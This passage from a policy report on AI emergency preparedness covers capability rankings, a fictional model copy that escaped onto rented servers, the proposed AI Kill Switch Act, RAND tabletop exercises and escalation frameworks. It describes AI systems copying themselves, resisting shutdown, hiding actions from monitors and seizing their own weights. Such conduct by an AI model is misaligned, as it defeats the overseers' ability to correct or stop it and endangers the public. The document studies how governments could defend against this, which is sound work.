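| Coordinate agencies and companies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Restrict customers' access to a model | 2, 2 | 3, 2, N | – | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cut off computing power | 1, 2 | – | 3, 2, N | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

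Coordination ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps somewhat in every scenario and does little harm. Cutting off computing power ranks last. It does almost nothing about the hospital attack, where the criminals run a downloaded model on their own machines. It would help against a seizure of power, but its severe side effects disqualify it. Under the worst-case rule, only the escaped model counts, and the cut-off ranks first. It would rank first even if its side effects in that scenario were severe, because side effects don't count under that rule.

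The result depends heavily on individual judgements. If a rater decided that officials could not carry out the cut-off without coordinating first, coordination would become necessary in the escaped-model scenario and tie for first place under the worst-case rule.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. The research team did the rating, and no capability received more than two ratings, so the results only illustrate the method, as the researchers say.

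Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most decision rules. The researchers suggest that, if this holds up in a larger study, a government could start preparing before agreeing on which risks matter most.

The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five accept a capability that is only moderately effective. The fifth counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, and the ranking changed a lot under it. Mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while restricting or shutting down a deployed AI system passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Good coordination is useful in almost any crisis, but officials also need effective measures to carry out.

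Loss of control made the greatest demands. Some scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and the researchers conclude that a government missing any one of them might as well have none. If a government had a 90% chance of each capability working, and the chances were independent, all 12 would work with probability

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

That conclusion is probably too bleak. It relies on raters correctly judging that a capability has no substitute, in emergencies that no government has faced. A partial response might also limit the damage even if it didn't end the crisis.

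The pilot's answers on improvisation are more useful to planners. Raters thought a competent government could improvise part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks, because it already has health agencies and cyber defenders. They put the gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise at 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, compared with 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power. The numbers are rough, but the pattern is plausible and fits the British register, which has plans for disease and hacking but lists AI itself as a chronic risk.

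### Hidden forecasts

Capability-based planning is supposed to let planners prepare without predicting which disaster will happen. Critics can argue that choosing the scenarios is itself a prediction. If planners give each scenario equal weight, a class of disaster with more scenarios has more influence on the plan.

Suppose planners added three more escaped-model scenarios to the toy table, with the same ratings. Coordination would still lead, with a no-regret score of 7. But cutting off computing power would rise from 1 to 4 and overtake restricting access, which would stay at 2, even though planners had learned nothing new about either capability.

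In the mid-2000s the US government based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list therefore favoured counterterrorism, and the scenarios continued to influence it long after the threats had changed.

Mengesha and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios implicitly gives some disasters more weight than others, but argue that fixing the three choices in advance at least makes the bias visible. This only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to pick the classes and the choices, and taking the more severe scenario skews the set towards extreme cases.

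They also compared their scenarios with five possible futures that the British government published in June 2026. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but only 14% were compatible with "Slow Burn". The set therefore does include a forecast that AI will advance quickly. That seems reasonable after a year in which models went from failing Britain's hardest hacking test to passing it every time. Planners should still recalculate the rankings with different weights and rely most on the capabilities that stay near the top.

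### The cost of preparing broadly

Katharine Hammond, who ran Britain's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the COVID-19 inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her office did not realistically have the capacity. The same objection applies to planning for dozens of AI scenarios.

Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios requires 1,820 assessments. At ten minutes each, that is about 300 hours, or eight working weeks for one expert. Even with ten experts, the analysis would cost very little compared with a national emergency.

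The capabilities themselves could cost far more, and the method gives little help in weighing that expense. A capability gets the best score for side effects if it requires only money and effort, however much money that is. An extremely expensive stockpile could therefore count as "no-regret". Officials would need to add prices before using the rankings to set a budget.

Some spending on preparing for AI disasters would also help in other emergencies. The British government already prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. Witnesses told the parliamentary inquiry behind *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that this general resilience helps in unexpected disasters, and that concentrating on specific hazards can weaken that resilience. But backup generators and emergency stockpiles would not give anyone the authority or technical means to stop an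 escaped model.

For a capability that only the worst cases require, officials can ask how likely the disaster would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a government could spend $50 million on preparations that would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion disaster by 10%, or $100 billion:

break-even chance = $50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.05%

The preparations would be worth buying if the disaster had more than a 0.05% chance of happening during their useful life. That threshold is within the lowest likelihood band on the British register, so a disaster could score 1 out of 5 for likelihood and still be worth preparing for. Officials would still have to guess the damage and how much the preparations would help, but they would not need a precise estimate of the disaster's likelihood.

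*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by Chinese and British researchers, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences, without numerical thresholds. Under this scheme, frequent but localised harms get a quick response. For urgent risks with widespread and hard-to-reverse consequences, developers test models before deployment and keep a way to shut them down. This avoids ranking everyday fraud against human extinction on a single scale, but judging urgency partly by harms that have already occurred favours familiar dangers.

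A government can start by deciding which agency would lead in each class of crisis. This coordination costs little and helps in most scenarios, so the government does not have to choose between likely and worst cases for everything. In the pilot, the capabilities that only existential scenarios required were the containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. That list is short enough for a government to estimate the cost of each capability and decide which to fund, with legal limits to stop leaders from misusing these capabilities.

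Britain could try this soon. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each, and plans to make changes from 2027. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body is responsible for working out which response capabilities would be needed across government in AI emergencies.

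## Responding to an AI emergency: who detects, decides and contains

A government with the tools to respond to an AI emergency also needs to decide who may use them. Suppose a copy of a model made by Halden, the fictional developer from earlier sections, is running on rented servers in Ohio and the Netherlands. Halden did not put it there, and nobody knows yet whether a thief did or the model copied itself. The copy is looking for weaknesses in hospital networks but has not hurt anyone.

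The United States does not appear to have a national plan for responding to an AI emergency. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan mentions incident response, but CNAS (2025) found that it left questions about legal authority open. Officials would have to improvise with plans and laws meant for cyberattacks and natural disasters.

### Detection and warning

A private company would probably notice the problem first. The cloud provider might spot unusual activity, a hospital might detect the probing, or Halden might discover that someone had copied its weights. CISA accepts reports of cyberattacks, but no federal agency appears to be responsible for looking for runaway models on rented computers. Halden might not have to report the copy, because California's reporting law covers few incidents that don't involve injuries.

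In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early proposal for the US government, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios: a developer loses control of a model that speeds up AI research, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and someone uses an openly released model to make a biological weapon. For each, they asked how federal officials would find out and what they could do. In two of the three, the developer's staff were among the first to know. Scenarios like these can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't show how often those gaps would matter.

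Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. They also wanted government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. They expected to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report safety test results and owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the federal government now has fewer guaranteed sources of warning than when they wrote.

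A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Wasil and colleagues worried that a junior official would not know whom to call, or that a senior one would not see why a model that was good at AI research was dangerous. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, finds a similar problem among developers, whose safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The report covers detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, and that developers rehearse how they would raise the alarm.

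In the Halden case, the warning would probably go to CISA. In November the agency gave its staff internal guidance on major threats and its ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). But CISA is not part of the White House's AI task force, and experts say the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

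### Declaring an emergency

The closest thing to a federal plan is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. It puts the FBI in charge of pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security, now mostly through CISA, in charge of helping victims. A December 2024 draft update, which CISA does not appear to have finished, includes a six-level severity scale. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes the scale as running from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

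Halden's copy might start at yellow, the level for an incident that could have wider consequences, and stay there until it did some damage. The scale works for attacks with visible effects, but it is less helpful when a model has done no harm yet and may soon be much harder to stop.

Officials would also have to decide what kind of incident they faced. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October define a super intelligence (SI) control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of the problem in such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The practices count an agent as instructed even if its instructions come from an attacker.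 If a thief is running Halden's model, the incident is therefore a cyberattack but not a control incident. If the model copied itself, it is a control incident and perhaps also a cyberattack.

That distinction mattered a great deal in a RAND exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with players acting as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents launched the attack on their own and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

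Some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. Others suspected a rogue AI and wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could not easily do both. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But players did not know which systems the government could shut down, and they thought it had no plan for finding and switching off the compromised ones.

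RAND counted only 17 current or former officials among the 50 players, and the rest were analysts. The exercise is therefore better evidence of the questions a crisis would raise than of how a real administration would answer them.

The president could declare a national emergency over the Halden copy, but a declaration only activates powers that Congress has already put in other laws. Congress did not design any of those powers for a runaway model.

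### Containment and the AI Kill Switch Act

The quickest way to stop the copy in Ohio is for the cloud provider to suspend the account under its contract. If the provider refused, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers, since breaking into hospital networks is a crime. In a partial precedent from 2021, a court let the FBI remove hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned American servers.

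American officials have no authority over the Dutch servers. They could ask the Dutch police for help through the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members each keep a contact point open at all hours. They could not use that channel if the second data centre were in China, which has not joined the treaty.

No U.S. federal law clearly lets an official order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would create that power. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.

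The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behaviour its developer or operator did not intend.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
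- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve its records and the model's weights, and warn users. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

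The bill would do little to stop the Halden copy. The order would go to Halden, which does not control the servers in Ohio or the Netherlands, and the bill would not cover a cloud company that only rents out computers. Officials could make Halden shut down its legitimate service, but this would hurt its customers and leave the copy running. The bill also exempts structured testing, and it is unclear whether that exemption would still apply after a model left its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July.

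A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that no law guarantees that developers can switch off their most powerful models. This is the best argument for the bill, because developers can build and test a shutdown system before any emergency. But in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill to solve cyber intrusions immediately. He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Reason adds that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction" to the July break-in, but this seems unfair, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

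Governments cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even with a warrant or a shutdown order. They would have to concentrate on protecting likely targets, although cloud providers could still cut off customers who ran dangerous copies at scale.

### How far to escalate

Governments also need to decide how much disruption they will accept to contain a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses by severity and by whether an AI is deliberately resisting control. The framework comes from comparisons with nuclear strategy, stock markets and power grids, and nobody has tested it in an exercise or a real incident.

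| Class | An AI is resisting control | Systems are interacting in ways nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic shutdown switches, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting off computing power, splitting or shutting down networks | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing the national network |
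| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutting down power and industry despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip without anyone's approval and are easy to reset, like the rules that automatically halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against an AI resisting control, officials would instead escalate step by step, with more senior approval for each step, and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. Halden's copy is already at the bottom of Class 1 because it is running in two data centres and needs an international response.

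This distinction is useful, but officials can apply it only if they can tell whether the AI is resisting them, and the framework leaves out the detection and verification they would need to do so. Gruetzemacher also suggests using a class of measures once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. That could be too late for a model that is still spreading. It would make more sense to compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the damage it would prevent.

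False alarms limit how much officials can automate. Suppose cloud companies check 100,000 large computing rentals every day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. That produces 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real runaway model appears once a year, more than 99.9% of the alarms are false. At that rate, customers might tolerate an automatic pause of a few minutes, but a hospital could not tolerate losing its servers. Gruetzemacher likewise considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the most extreme measures.

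### Services, public communication and recovery

If officials shut down Halden's own service, a hospital that uses it to sort scans would need another way to sort them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about businesses in general. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider whether developers must be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it did not have the same fault.

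Gruetzemacher makes a broader case for backups, arguing that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. The priorities include food, medicines and electricity. Other proposals would make it harder for an AI to become unstoppable, for example by giving power plants a physical off switch that software cannot override and requiring robots to get regular authorisation from systems under human control. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable. That is plausible for backup food supplies, which would help in many other disasters, but rebuilding robots and power systems would be expensive.

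No agency clearly has the job of informing the public about a runaway model, though CISA would probably do it. Its November 30 alert about hackers using AI agents is a reasonable template. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency listed the tools attackers were using and told organisations to disconnect unnecessary systems from the internet and decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. It did not disclose how many incidents it had handled. In two of the American RAND exercises, players worried that the public might panic or try to fight the AI on their own.

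Officials need to remove the threat before reconnecting everything. Gruetzemacher warns that a surviving copy could start again once they relax their measures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October practices likewise advise confirming containment before agents resume work. In the United States, Halden and the cloud providers would largely decide for themselves when it was safe to restart. If hospitals had failed, the president could authorise federal disaster aid.

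Someone should investigate the emergency afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to examine major breaches for the Department of Homeland Security, but the department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. Halden would probably investigate itself or choose its own investigators, as OpenAI did.

### Which recommendations governments have adopted

| Recommendation | Source | Position in December 2026 |
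|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | Wasil and colleagues | No sign of a federal programme |
| Government auditors inside companies | Wasil and colleagues | Not adopted; six companies have agreed to outside auditors they hire themselves |
| Federal AI emergency office | Wasil and colleagues | Not adopted |
| Plans and drills for AI emergencies | Wasil and colleagues | Voluntary guidance for companies; no public national plan |
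| Consider mandatory incident reports | Somani and colleagues | In force in California and the EU; New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027 |
| Shared definition of loss of control | Somani and colleagues | Federal definition of a control incident, without a trigger for a national response |
| Circuit breakers for AI systems | Gruetzemacher | Voluntary guidance on stopping agents quickly |
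| Food and power supplies that can survive a shutdown | Gruetzemacher | No public programme designed for AI emergencies |

Governments may have taken these steps for other reasons. NIST, for instance, presents the October practices as progress on the AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the environments where developers test models. The practices help developers contain a model but give officials no power over one that has escaped.

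### China, Europe and California

China has included AI in its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and recovering. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing monitoring and prevention. Guidelines from a national standards committee sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and apply the four phases to them.

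*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding developers' safety frameworks to this system. The frameworks' if-then commitments would belong to the first phase, and regular tests of developers' models to the second. Zhang and colleagues want China to make both mandatory. The three Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks had not done so, and neither had some foreign companies.

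The proposal would give Chinese officials earlier warning but do less to help them respond. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. China's existing AI rules also deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Its regulators can still act quickly, however. When companies and local governments rushed to adopt an AI agent called OpenClaw in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

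In the Halden case, Dutch authorities would deal with the servers in the Netherlands. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model, but such an order, like the American bill, would not cover a copy on someone else's computers. National cyber agencies use a network called EU-CyCLONe to coordinate their response to large attacks.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of exercises in which RAND, UK AISI and the Canadian institute Mila tested senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. When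 an equally capable open model appeared, the government lost what leverage it had.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not check the developer's account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad public warning or silence. Both sets of RAND exercises showed a lack of government expertise and planning. This agreement makes the finding more credible, although RAND designed both sets.

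Britain could adapt its broad emergency powers to an AI emergency. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when existing laws are not enough to deal with a serious emergency. The regulations could probably cover a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report about Halden's model, alert other agencies and coordinate help for hospitals. SB 53 does not let the office order anyone to switch the model off, and even if it did, a state office would have no authority over a Dutch data centre.

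### Coordination across companies and borders

Nobody has the formal job of declaring an international AI emergency. In public health, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) does this, and countries must report a potential emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. But after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020, many governments did little until March. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify both who declares an emergency and what countries will do afterwards.

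Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly concludes from the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack that crises usually speed up existing arrangements and seldom create new ones. In 2008, for example, the US Federal Reserve could quickly lend more dollars to European central banks because it had set up the first credit lines with them in December 2007. Chatham House recommends drafting AI agreements before a crisis. One precedent is the US draft of limits on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, written years before countries agreed to them in 2016.

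Chatham House also proposes emergency channels between leaders, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and teams of experts from allied AI institutes who could help during a crisis. The international network that includes CAISSI and UK AISI would be a sensible base, but its members mostly study and test models, so they would need a clear emergency role. A hotline to China would be harder to arrange but probably more valuable, given how much the American players wanted Chinese help against a rogue AI.

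Companies need to coordinate as well. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans for responding to specified scenarios. A public authority would compare the plans. In the Halden case, it might find that the cloud provider planned to delete the copy at once while the FBI needed it preserved as evidence. Companies could put up a deposit that they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. They may resist because a published plan limits their freedom and could be used against them in court, so the most sensitive plans would have to stay confidential.

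Regular exercises would help test such plans. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, and the Canadian think tank CIGI hosted a day of AI security scenarios with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately.

### Preventing abuse of emergency powers

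A leader who can switch off a dangerous model can also switch off a critic's company or a service that opponents rely on. Thierer thinks the Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. Nobody can know in advance whether that is true, but the government's treatment of Anthropic in June makes the concern reasonable.

As safeguards, the bill requires the secretary to keep an order proportionate and report it to Congress, and it lets the company go to court. But the list of qualifying incidents is very broad. It sets no minimum level of harm for a model that hides an action from a monitor or pursues an unintended goal, and models do both fairly often. A secretary who wanted to act against a particular developer could probably find a qualifying incident. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection, and an appeals court might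 take weeks to apply it. The bill also sets no expiration date for orders.

Chatham House recommends that emergency powers take effect only under conditions defined in advance, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Congress could amend the bill to require a minimum level of actual or imminent harm and to end each order after a week or two unless a judge renews it. It could also create a separate, narrower power over cloud providers, limited to the servers where officials have evidence that a dangerous model is running. Officials could then stop the Halden copy in Ohio without shutting down Halden's service for everyone else.
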